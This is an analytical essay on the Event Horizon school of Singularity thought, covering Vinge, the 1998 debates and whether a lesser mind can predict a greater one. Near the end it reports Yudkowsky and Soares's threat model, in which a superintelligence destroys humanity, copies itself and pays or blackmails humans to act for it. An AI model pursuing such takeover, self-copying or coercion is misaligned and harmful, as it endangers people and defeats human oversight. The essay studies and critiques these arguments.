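# The "Event Horizon" School in Yudkowsky's "Three Major Singularity Schools" (2007)

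## The 2007 essay and its three schools

The technological singularity, or "the Singularity", is a supposed turning point in history that technology will bring about. Some people use the term for a period of ever faster invention, others for the arrival of minds that surpass the best human ones, and others for a date past which nobody today can foresee anything. In a short essay, *Three Major Singularity Schools*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted ideas about the Singularity into three schools of thought: Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion.

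Yudkowsky was then 28 and a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, Bailey (2007) described the institute's chief goal as ensuring that any smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to humans. The essay appeared on the institute's blog and is dated 30 September 2007 in MIRI's archive. About three weeks earlier, Yudkowsky had presented the same schools at the institute's second Singularity Summit in San Francisco, which drew about 600 people.

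By 2007 Yudkowsky had been arguing about the word "Singularity" for more than a decade. In November 1996 he wrote to a mailing list of the Extropians, a group who hoped to overcome human limits through technology, and proposed a form letter to introduce newcomers to the Singularity. Hal Finney (1996) replied that some members of the list already used the term to mean a literally infinite rate of progress, while for others it was "more of an event horizon". Two years later Yudkowsky contributed to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, in which Robin Hanson (1998) collected comments on the ideas of Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science fiction writer most closely associated with the word.

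By 2007, Yudkowsky was irritated that people kept mashing distinct ideas into what he called "Singularity paste" and treating evidence for one idea as evidence for another. To separate the ideas, he wrote down each school's modest thesis (the core claim), its bolder one (the strong claim) and the names of its advocates. He held that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict.

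### Accelerating Change

The core claim of Accelerating Change is that people underestimate future change. They generally expect the coming decades to bring roughly as much change as past ones did, but technological change feeds on itself and so accelerates. Change is faster now than it was 500 years ago, and it was faster then than 5,000 years ago. Suppose some capacity doubles every two years. In ten years it grows from 1 to 32, a gain of 31. Someone who expects the same gain over the next ten years will predict 63, but the true figure will be 1,024.

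The strong claim is that technological change follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a technology will arrive. If a technology keeps doubling in capability every two years, for example, it will reach about a million times today's level after twenty doublings, or forty years. Yudkowsky writes that adherents expect to predict the timing of thresholds such as the creation of artificial intelligence in this way.

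The best-known advocate is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist who popularized the idea in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Kurzweil predicts that the Singularity will arrive in 2045. Bailey reported that, at the 2007 Summit, Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 laptop would have enough computing power to simulate a human brain within 15 years, and that AIs would exist before 2030. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg (2009) explains why Kurzweil expects exponential growth to continue. Any one method, such as shrinking transistors, gives exponential growth only until engineers exhaust it, but then a new method takes over. Yudkowsky also lists the futurist John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*.

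Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, questioned the school's core claim at the same Summit. He pointed out that world output had grown at a fairly steady 1.6 percent a year over the past century and that life expectancy showed no acceleration either. Kurzweil answered that his projections mostly concern information technology, and that output figures don't reflect how much better products have become. That is a fair defence of his forecasts for computing, but it leaves the school with a narrower subject than technological change in general.

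### Intelligence Explosion

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and statistician, coined the phrase "intelligence explosion". In a 1965 passage that Sandberg quotes, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

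Yudkowsky's core claim for the school generalizes this argument. Intelligence is the source of technology, so if technology can make minds smarter than the smartest existing humans, the process becomes a feedback loop. The improved minds need not be artificial. People with brain-computer interfaces would probably use their improved brains to design better interfaces.

For the strong claim, Yudkowsky compares the growth of intelligence to a nuclear chain reaction. Each improvement in intelligence sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as each fission in a critical mass sets off more than one further fission. If each improvement triggers k others on average, a single improvement leads to a total of 1 + k + k² + …, counting itself. When k is 0.9, the total is 10 and the process dies out. When k is above 1, the series has no finite sum, and growth continues until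 a physical limit or some other outside constraint stops it. Yudkowsky expects the process to produce superintelligence, meaning minds orders of magnitude more powerful than human ones, before it reaches such a limit. He also expects it to be fast, since progress would then run at the speed of transistors rather than neurons. At the Summit he illustrated the difference with a mind sped up a millionfold, which would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds.

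The essay gives no argument that k is greater than 1. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) had discussed the question at more length and with less confidence. It described an AI that rewrites its own program, and a point at which each gain in intelligence improves the program's efficiency enough to produce another gain at least as large. Yudkowsky guessed that such an AI would stall below human level and then shoot past it, but he allowed that it might stall at human level instead.

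Yudkowsky lists himself beside Good as an advocate of the same school, so the essay's account of the Event Horizon school comes from someone who belongs to a different one. He also had a reason to keep the schools separate. On his website he complains that the word "Singularity" has picked up "unsavory connotations" and says that the Singularity he works on has little to do with Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which is the standard example of Kurzweil's curves. This does not make the classification wrong, and he does not shield his own school. Its strong claim is at least as bold as those of the other two, and he includes it among the claims that tend to conflict.

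### Event Horizon

In physics, an event horizon is the boundary around a black hole that an outside observer cannot see past, because no light escapes from behind it. According to Bailey, Yudkowsky told the Summit audience that Vinge had found it difficult to write stories about a future with greater-than-human intelligence, because people would be to such an intelligence as ants are to people. The novelist could not see what those minds would go on to build, much as an observer cannot see past an event horizon.

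In the core claim, Yudkowsky says that humans have been the smartest beings on the planet for the last hundred thousand years, and that human brains have produced all social and technological progress. He predicts that technology will soon be able to improve on human intelligence, through artificial intelligence or brain-computer interfaces. He concludes that this will make the future "weirder by far than most science fiction", with a difference in kind that goes beyond impressive gadgets.

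The argument for a difference in kind is that a technology that improves on human intelligence changes the minds that do the inventing. Every earlier invention, from agriculture to nuclear weapons, changed what human minds had to work with but left the minds much as they were. In a five-minute talk he wrote the same year, Yudkowsky contrasted this with a future in which soldiers have super-strong bionic arms, which is easy to imagine but would not matter nearly as much, since humanity "did not rise to prominence on Earth by lifting heavier weights".

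Finney had already challenged this way of thinking in 1996. If a singularity is a point past which earlier people could not comprehend life, he wrote, then humanity is arguably in the middle of one now, because people from a few thousand years ago would find most present-day activities incomprehensible. On that view, the horizon is not a unique event and moves closer as progress speeds up. Yudkowsky's wording of the core claim allows a reply. Brains like a Bronze Age farmer's created the office worker's world, and the farmer's child, raised in a modern city, could learn to live there. Nothing guarantees that an unimproved human could learn to live among minds of a different kind. But this reply depends on the premise that smarter-than-human intelligence is near, which the essay supports only with the word "shortly", without a curve or a date.

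In Yudkowsky's account, the school's strong claim is that the future after the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence is "absolutely unpredictable". The school argues that a person would have to be at least as smart as a superhuman intelligence to know what it would do. His example is that only somebody who plays at the level of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, can say where it will move.

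A person can easily accept the core claim and reject the strong one. Expecting a future stranger than science fiction is already a vague forecast, and it leaves room for others. The strong claim rules out any forecast, since the word "absolutely" excludes even partial success. It also goes further than the metaphor behind the school's name, because an event horizon limits what an outsider can see, not what an outsider can work out. A reader of Luke Muehlhauser's *FAI FAQ draft*, an introduction to the subject from about 2011, pointed out that physicists can calculate quite well what happens to an object as it crosses an event horizon, and that their theory breaks down only at or near the singularity itself.

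He names a single advocate, Vinge, and adds that this thesis is the original meaning of "Singularity".

### What counts as a school

Yudkowsky had come across many other definitions of the Singularity but left most of them out because they usually lack separate premises and conclusions. He held that a school of thought, or even a single thesis, needs "an internal structure of argument", which a definition alone does not provide. All three schools have this structure, so critics can identify which step they reject. Adherents of Accelerating Change infer from smooth curves that they can date inventions. Good and Yudkowsky infer the feedback loop from the premise that intelligence produces technology. Adherents of the Event Horizon school infer unpredictability from the limits of lesser minds.

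His example of a failure is the definition in the Extropians' old FAQ, which said the Singularity was the inflection point, when technological development is fastest, just before it begins to slow. (Sandberg recorded the same definition in *The Singularity*, an entry on his Transhuman Page.) Yudkowsky asks what makes this moment interesting apart from its definition, and what would follow if it came.

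Sandberg models the growth of knowledge with the logistic equation X′ = r(K − X)X, in which X is what people know, K is all there is to know and r sets the pace. Growth is nearly exponential at first and levels off as X approaches K. It is fastest when X equals K/2, and every logistic curve has such a point, whether it describes human knowledge or a yeast population. Calling that point the Singularity therefore doesn't help predict when it will come or what life will be like afterwards.

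Yet the same equation suggests that Yudkowsky's verdict applies more to the FAQ's wording than to the idea. Sandberg's premise for the model is that the universe may contain only a finite number of useful facts, which become harder to find as people discover more of them. One consequence he draws is that the inflection point would mark a historically very brief passage from a pre-technological state to a maximally advanced one. This premise and consequence give the inflection point the internal structure that Yudkowsky asked for, so it could qualify as a thesis.

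Yudkowsky also lists a "dreaded fourth meaning" of the word, which he calls Apocalyptism. In his parody, the Singularity is a religion for geeks, in which a bunch of crazy nerds believe that "some kind of unspecified huge nerd thing is going to happen". He imagines that people get this idea from a blog post about a newspaper article. Apocalyptism belongs on the list because people really do understand the word this way, but it isn't a thesis that anyone can argue for or against, because an unspecified event has no stated cause or consequence. Yudkowsky blames careless outsiders for this meaning, which is a little too kind to his own circle, since Sandberg's page, written for transhumanists, opens with a joke definition of the Singularity as "the Techno-Rapture".

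### Reception

According to Sandberg, the philosopher Nick Bostrom was the first to note the three major groupings, in 1998. Sandberg found the same three among the nine meanings of "technological singularity" he counted in the literature. Yudkowsky added a distinction between a modest claim and a bold one within each. His labels spread quickly among people who already followed the subject. Futurismic's *The three schools of Singularitarianism* reported that by early 2009 the transhumanist writer Michael Anissimov was using them to argue that the word "singularity" had lost any useful meaning.

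Muehlhauser, who later ran the Singularity Institute, built his draft on the three meanings and cited the essay for them. One commenter replied that many versions of the Singularity are hybrids. Kurzweil, for example, gives artificial intelligence a large part in his version and makes points about prediction similar to Vinge's. The criticism is valid for the lists of advocates, since an author can hold claims from several schools, but the claims themselves are still distinct.

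Others settled on one meaning of "Singularity". The later *Singularity FAQ* uses the word only for the intelligence explosion, but its list of forecasts at first included dates for other kinds of Singularity. A reader objected that what Kurzweil predicts for 2045 has little in common with what Yudkowsky expects, and the author corrected the page. Bostrom set the word aside altogether at the start of *Superintelligence* (2014), declining to write about the "miscellaneous notions" that people gather under it.

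In November 2026, the wiki of LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, still arranged its entry by the three schools, with a note that the site focuses mainly on the intelligence explosion. Its summary of the Event Horizon school includes the principle that a predictor must be at least as smart as the agent being predicted. The summary attributes this argument to Vinge, although the wording closely follows Yudkowsky's.

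## What Vinge claimed, and how he restated it

### The word and the metaphor

Yudkowsky closes his essay by saying that Vinge "coined the word" Singularity. Vinge gave the word the meaning that matters here but did not invent it, as he acknowledged from 1993 on. He traced it to an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann. In that obituary, *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. Ulam did not record which of the two men chose the phrase, and he did not mention thinking machines.

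In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge dated his first use of "technological singularity" to a scientific panel in 1982. He agreed with von Neumann that the situation would become unknowable, but gave a different reason, that technology would create something smarter than humans. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, had already written that without superhuman minds, faster progress would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

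The dictionary's earliest quotation for this sense comes from Vinge's column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The column predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Vinge said that the prospect already troubled science fiction writers, and that anyone who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead had to have a nuclear war happen before then.

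Vinge's image was the centre of a black hole, and other people changed it to the edge, the event horizon. A commenter on the *FAI FAQ draft* noticed that Vinge's 1993 essay mentions neither black holes nor event horizons, and wondered whether the analogy came from another of his pieces. The black hole came from his *Omni* column. "Event horizon" appears in Stewart Brand's introduction to Vinge's essay in *Whole Earth Review*, dated December 1993, nearly three years before Finney used the phrase on the Extropians' list. Brand, who had first met the idea in Vinge's 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*, wondered whether humanity was approaching a metaphorical event horizon "beyond which everything becomes unrecognizable".

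Vinge explained in 1998 that he had in mind a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description becomes necessary. This fits the centre of a black hole better than its edge, because physicists can look for a better theory of the centre, but no theory would let an observer outside the horizon see in. Vinge did not insist on the difference, and in the same reply he accepted "wall" and "prediction horizon" as part of what he had wanted to convey.

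### The 1993 essay

Vinge presented his fullest statement in March 1993, at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He listed four ways science might produce greater-than-human intelligence: computers might "wake up"; large networks might do so together with their users; the link between a person and a computer might become so close that the user counted as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain.

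Three of these routes depend on computer hardware, which had improved along "an amazingly steady curve" for decades. From that trend Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. His acquaintance Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), a reprint with notes he added in 2003, keeps the same range.

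He then argued, by analogy with animals, that progress would become much faster once greater minds drove it. An animal species adapts about as fast as natural selection works, because it has to try each solution in the world. Humans can run "what-if's" in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would open a period as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. The new minds could also create still more intelligent ones, on a still shorter time scale. Vinge expected "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", in which developments that people had thought were a million years away would arrive within the next century.

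Vinge quoted Good's passage on the intelligence explosion and complained that Good had left out the most disturbing part. The kind of machine Good described, he wrote, would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

The essay takes up prediction only at this point, through writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do. Vinge reported that more and more of them "felt an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but their most careful extrapolations now led to it in the near future. Even interplanetary empires now seemed to belong to a posthuman age, as galactic empires once had.

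This is good evidence that the future had become hard to write about. It is weaker evidence that nobody can predict it, because a novelist needs characters, motives and scenes, while a forecaster can manage with much less. The animal analogy doesn't show that either, since it is mostly about speed. The strong claim of 2007 depends on a rule that a predictor must be as intelligent as the mind it predicts, and Vinge's essay contains no such rule.

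Vinge's account contains ideas from all three of the schools Yudkowsky later distinguished. Vinge dated the Singularity by extending a hardware curve, as Kurzweil later would, and described minds that build better minds, as Good had. He also wrote of a wall across the future, which is the Event Horizon idea. He identified the essence of the Singularity as "superhumanity" in one place and the "intellectual runaway" in another. This puts him at least as close to Good and Yudkowsky as to the Event Horizon school, which Yudkowsky attributes to him alone.

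After describing the wall, he spent much of the essay speculating about what lay beyond it. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years would still not arrive at a human insight. He thought that people could form their "best guesses about the post-Singularity world" by considering the strong kind. He guessed that strongly superhuman beings would exchange thoughts much faster than speech or writing allows. They could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and their self-awareness would grow or shrink to suit the problem. Ideas of good and evil that assume separate, unchanging minds would no longer apply. He thought human extinction was possible, and so was a world that kept minds of human ability as components, some of them so single-minded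 that people today would put them in a mental hospital.

He also thought that people could not prevent the Singularity but might influence the result by setting its initial conditions, much as a small push can start an avalanche. He admitted that people might not know which push was right. In his 2003 notes, he wrote that their influence depended on how fast the transition happened. A "hard takeoff", which takes a few hundred hours, would be very hard to plan for. A "soft takeoff", which takes decades or more than a century, would leave time for thought and experiment.

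Vinge put the claim most strongly two years after the essay, when he told Kevin Kelly in the *Wired* interview *Singular Visionary* that he used the term "singularity" because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". Later in the interview, he suggested that the Singularity might explain Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of other intelligent life, because older civilizations might have become too weird for anyone to interact with. That is a guess about what happens after a Singularity, and astronomers could refute it by finding one such civilization whose behavior we could understand.

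### The objections of 1998

Hanson, an economist, felt that conversations about Vinge's concept ranged too widely to test it, so he invited 34 people to comment on it for his 1998 collection. Thirteen sent comments and Vinge replied, then the debate moved to the Extropians' mailing list for two weeks in September. Unlike the critics Vinge was used to, these mostly accepted that someone could build a machine equal to a human mind, but they objected to his word "unknowable".

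Bostrom separated Vinge's claim that the world after the Singularity is unpredictable from his claims about superintelligence and the speed of progress, and called it very strong. It means that people know little about that world and cannot find out more. He argued that anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to bring about a good Singularity rather than a bad one, because they could not tell what their choices would lead to.

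He then predicted that a superintelligence would probably start to colonize space, in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, some of their behaviour would be predictable from economic reasoning. Its human creators might also give a superintelligence their own values, which it would then have the power to realize. In that case a forecaster could begin by asking who was likely to build it and what they valued. Each plausible set of values would define a "track" that ended in a world arranged to satisfy those values as fully as possible.

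Bostrom saw gaps in this reasoning. The builders might make a serious mistake and create a mind with values nobody intended. Even if we knew its values, it could be very hard to work out which physical arrangement would best satisfy them, or what life in such a world would feel like. The forecast of expansion also depends on the superintelligence wanting more than one planet can supply. But people can examine these assumptions and argue for or against them, which they could not do if nothing could be known about the period.

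Hanson disputed Vinge's claim that posthumans would be as incomprehensible to humans as humans are to goldfish. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans have a general language and can reason about minds very unlike their own, so the gap between humans and posthumans need not resemble the one between goldfish and humans. Groups of people also understand and manage systems that no single member could. He saw "no sharp horizon", only a view that "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual".

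In *Incomprehensible Minds*, a message to the same list that July, Hanson (1998) had argued that people can already use their sciences of mind to imagine many kinds of possible minds. His opponents, who expected incomprehensible gods, would have to believe that these sciences have missed the most important concepts, and that human brains could never grasp those concepts. They would also have to believe that such gods will appear, and become the minds that matter, before anyone has built many of the kinds people can already imagine.

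Hanson's argument is strong against the idea that humans could never understand a superhuman mind, but it gives less reason to think they could predict events. He trusted human understanding "given enough of us and enough time", and Vinge's runaway would take away that time. An explanation that takes humanity fifty years to work out is no use for forecasting events that happen in a week.

The physicist Michael Nielsen wrote that a forecaster only has to give some futures a higher probability than others, and need not be certain. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but people had good reason to think it very likely. Forecasts about a world dominated by machines might be much less reliable than that and still be useful.

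Nielsen proposed starting with what superhuman minds could not do. Special relativity implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, so superhuman minds very probably cannot do either. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. Nielsen's example from computer science was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of a huge circuit from a short description of it. Theorists have proved that no ordinary computer can solve it efficiently in general. Any intelligence would face the same limits, so the word "absolutely" in the 2007 strong claim cannot be right. Nielsen admitted that such limits were arguably not very interesting, and he was unsure whether anyone could say much about the politics or economics of a world with superhuman minds.

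On the mailing list, Finney (1998) argued that the insect comparison supported the other side. Insects do not understand people, but they probably do not understand anything else either. The fair question, he argued, is whether their simple model of the world still works when they encounter a human, and often it does. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, which is a successful prediction, since some people do try to catch butterflies. Ants, fleas and roaches live off human households. Humans might likewise foresee a few simple things about posthumans while missing almost everything the posthumans cared about.

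Finney's argument shows that a much lesser creature can predict something about a greater one, but not that it can predict the things its survival depends on. The butterfly's caution evolved over a very long history of encounters with large animals, and humans would meet the first superhuman minds without any such history. The ant also cannot use its model to predict a plan to pave over the nest.

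### Vinge's reply

Vinge opened his reply by reducing his position to two points. Superhuman intelligence seemed a plausible result of another few years of technical progress. If it came, it would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", which still allows for some understanding. He called this position the mild form of his claim and still thought it "very credible".

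Vinge's intuition still favoured strong unknowability, but he admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's claim that creatures capable of abstract thought can understand higher minds at least in a general way. He offered some intuitions, and apologized that several of them rested on assumptions about what superhumans would be like, particularly on analogies with distributed computer systems. Over the previous five or ten years, however, he had found a "more level-headed view" like Hanson's increasingly plausible.

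Vinge suggested that the self-aware part of a human being is probably a small fraction of what the brain does. A superhuman's conscious part might be no deeper than a person's but base its decisions on an immensely more capable unconscious. Such a being would seem like a human with extraordinarily good intuition, which Vinge found "fairly imaginable". This is a large concession, but it concerns what kind of creature a superhuman would be. An outsider could picture the creature quite well and still have trouble guessing its next invention, since even its own conscious part might be unable to say where its best ideas came from.

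Hanson had also asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who scolded anyone for analysing the world after the Singularity. Vinge did not, but he said he liked to speculate about superhumans himself, and that in a soft takeoff doing so would be "a matter of life and death". He thus largely accepted Bostrom's complaint about steering, since speculation can save lives only if it has some chance of being right.

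Vinge attached an essay from 1996 as an example of one "possible flavor of unknowability". In it, he wrote that the posthuman era is in a sense beyond human knowing, because the major players will be like gods, and then described that era in some detail. He imagined a worldwide network of billions of reasoning nodes, many of them superhuman, whose identities constantly merged and separated. He modeled it on bacteria, which swap genes across species, and on corporations, whose knowledge can survive their failure. Competition would be less a matter of life and death than among animals, because the losers would continue to take part.

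Hanson said he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", "though he for some reason still likes to use that word". He thought the real dispute was now about timing, since most thoughtful people would agree that their descendants might become very hard to imagine over a billion years, while Vinge expected much the same change within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Hanson was too generous about unknowability, since Vinge had just said that his intuition supported the strong version. But he was right that Vinge's claim depended heavily on the speed of the change.

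Vinge loosened the concept further in his message to the list on 16 September. Apart from his two points, he wrote, the form of the posthuman environment was "not at all specified or restricted". He enjoyed speculating about it, though he usually acknowledged first that he had no business doing so. He ranked a very hard takeoff from networks of many small processors as his first scenario. His second was that there would be no Singularity at all, because programmers would never learn to manage complex software. Hanson conceded with "O.K. Uncle" and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans.

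### The flatworm and the strong claim

Vinge kept the milder wording for some years. In a talk to computer professionals, Vinge (2005) described what follows the Singularity as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable" than earlier advances. He compared his own remarks on post-Singularity software to a tadpole's speculations about wetlands management.

Vinge returned to stronger language on 15 February 2007, seven months before Yudkowsky's essay appeared. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) told an audience interested in long-term thinking that events after the Singularity are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". Almost by definition, this made long-term thinking impractical in such a future. He therefore devoted the talk to futures without a Singularity, where planning more than fifty years ahead could have real value, although he still considered the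 Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. He did make one forecast about a future with a Singularity, saying that space settlements would probably be important there too, "but embedded in inconceivabilities". Bostrom had made a similar prediction about space in 1998 as evidence against Vinge.

Judged only against the 1995 interview and the 2007 talk, Yudkowsky's phrase "absolutely unpredictable" is a fair report of Vinge's view, and Vinge's 1998 admission about his intuition supports that reading. But Yudkowsky argues for it from the rule that only an equal can predict a mind. Vinge instead reasoned from the distance between humans and animals and, in the 2001 interview, from the fact that "the creative impetus would not be from us". When critics pressed him, he retreated to the claim that the future would be harder to understand than the past, which is much closer to the school's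 core claim than to its strong one.

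## Whether a lesser mind can predict a greater one

### The Deep Blue argument

The strong claim rests on Yudkowsky's Deep Blue example. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play chess as well as it does by making that move. The same reasoning applies to any mind smarter than the person trying to predict it. The conclusion is that nobody can predict the future such a mind would create.

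The chess argument is sound, but it only shows that a weaker player can't predict every move Deep Blue makes. The player may still predict many of them. A beginner can often see that Deep Blue is about to recapture a queen, and someone who predicted nineteen of its moves out of twenty might still lose because of the twentieth.

The argument also applies only to unaided minds. A person with a second copy of a chess program can find out exactly what the first will play, as long as both run on the same hardware and neither makes random choices. The person is no better at chess than before, although the person and the copy together play as well as the program. A copy of a smarter-than-human mind would be less useful. Someone would have to build it and give it everything the original knew, and its predictions would come too late unless it ran faster than the original.

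Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, describes another exception. In a very simple, closed domain, people may already know the best play, as they do in noughts and crosses, so no superhuman play is possible.

The bigger problem is that the last step of the argument goes from being unable to predict actions, such as the next move, to being unable to predict outcomes, such as who wins. A person who can't predict the moves may still be able to predict the result.

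### Predicting the win without the moves

Chess organizations rate players with the Elo system, which converts the difference between two ratings into an expected score. A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game. This is about 0.91 for a gap of 400 points and about 0.99 for a gap of 800, so with an 800-point advantage the stronger player should score about 99 points in 100 games.

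A spectator who doesn't know how the pieces move can make this forecast from the ratings alone. The weaker player can make it too, without being able to predict the stronger player's moves. As the gap in skill grows, the moves generally become harder to predict, but the result becomes more certain. If the strong claim were right, the result should also become harder to predict.

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined Garry Kasparov playing chess against "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster, and asked what he was predicting when he called Kasparov the better player. His own chess was too weak to tell them apart by their moves. To guess either player's next move, he would pick the one that looked best to him, so he would give the same answer for both. But he did expect the game to end in one of the many possible winning positions for Kasparov.

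Yudkowsky's everyday example was a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can predict that the car will end up at the airport without knowing which way the friend will turn at any junction, or even where the trip began.

Yudkowsky thought this a remarkable position. A commenter on the post disagreed, pointing out that a thermostat set to 20°C puts people in the same position. They can forecast the room's temperature months ahead, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The comparison is a good one, and it suggests that people can forecast an outcome without special insight into a superior mind if they know that something is steering towards a target and can reach it.

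A thought experiment in the Arbital entry shows that a person can make identical forecasts of two opponents' moves but very different forecasts of the outcome. On every turn, the person assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves. Another player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, yet she expects a much easier game against RandomBlue.

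If Deep Blue makes an unexpected move, she concludes that the program has probably found something she missed, and she becomes more pessimistic. The same move from RandomBlue makes her more optimistic, because it is probably a blunder. Yudkowsky had described the first effect in *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), writing that the more a superior opponent's move surprised him, the more confident he became that he would lose.

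This is a counterexample to the last step of the Deep Blue argument. If not knowing the moves made the outcome unpredictable, it would be equally unpredictable for both opponents. The opponents differ in that Deep Blue chooses its moves to win, and the argument for the strong claim does not use that fact.

Arbital calls this state of mind, in which a person becomes less sure of an agent's exact actions and more sure of their outcome, "Vingean uncertainty". The name honours Vinge, who once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The entry nevertheless rejects the idea that people can know nothing about beings smarter than themselves, an idea close to the Event Horizon school's strong claim as Yudkowsky had stated it.

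### Knowing the goal

All these forecasts depend on knowing the agent's goal. Yudkowsky could predict that he would arrive at the airport because he knew that his friend wanted him to catch the flight, and that the friend knew the city and planned well enough to get him there. Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win because they had designed it to. A passenger who doesn't know the driver's destination can't predict where he will end up, even if he knows that the driver is competent.

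Yudkowsky's own forecasts show how much depends on this condition. In 1998 he wrote that he could not model the Singularity, and he refused to say what life would be like afterwards. He did not know whether superintelligent minds would improve humans or take them apart for their atoms. Yet he was confident that the result would be good, because he expected such minds to be better than people at working out what is good and more likely to act on it. He was already predicting an outcome without predicting the actions that would lead to it, by making an assumption about the minds' goals.

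By 2008 Yudkowsky had made explicit the distinction between predicting an AI's actions and predicting their outcome. He described his life's work in these terms, saying he hoped to gain especially precise knowledge of what a friendly AI would bring about without knowing what it would do along the way.

His 2025 book with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, applies the distinction to a darker forecast. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they compare a superintelligence to Stockfish, a strong chess engine. People can be sure that Stockfish will beat any human without knowing which moves it will play. Yudkowsky and Soares are similarly confident that a superintelligence would destroy humanity, though they cannot say what strategy or technology it would use. They call such details "hard calls" and the outcome an "easy call".

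Yudkowsky and Soares's argument can't depend on knowing an AI's goals, because they also hold that nobody can foresee what an AI will want. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into it, but developers of a modern AI adjust billions of numbers until the outputs look right, and they can't tell from the numbers what its goals are. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this process to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies no energy. An AI trained to please people might end up wanting something just as far from what its developers intended.

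Unlike the passenger, they don't know the destination, so they argue that almost any goal an AI might have would be bad for humans, because the AI would use resources for its own purposes. People destroy the forests where orangutans live without wishing orangutans any harm. The Arbital entry applies the same reasoning to a milder example, in which someone who finds a huge alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that the cables carry power efficiently without knowing what the power is for.

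This is a legitimate way to forecast without knowing the goal, but it covers only what different goals have in common. The cables show that the aliens needed power, but not what they needed it for. The forecast of extinction therefore depends on how many of the goals that training might produce would leave humans alive. That question is more about training than intelligence, and the comparison with Stockfish doesn't help answer it.

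The comparison also assumes an equal start. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal estimated from the Elo gap that they had about a 1 in 1.3 million chance of beating Stockfish 14 in an ordinary game. But when Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won by avoiding complicated tactics and trading pieces at every opportunity. Many of the engine's traps worked, but it never had enough pieces left to recover.

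A forecast of who will win therefore has to consider what each side starts with. Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons to think that an AI could make up for a poor start, since it could copy itself, think faster than people, work without rest and pay or blackmail humans to act for it. These reasons may be good, but they need a separate argument because the Elo formula doesn't cover them.

### Yampolskiy's proof

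Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned the Deep Blue argument into an impossibility proof. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently predict" which specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if they know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions accurately.

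If being as smart as another mind just means being able to make the same decisions, the proof shows that no unaided person can predict every decision of a mind smarter than all people. The journal version's subtitle, "On the Impossibility of Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent", appropriately limits the claim to predicting every action. A person might still predict most of them, and Yampolskiy himself says that people could do better than chance.

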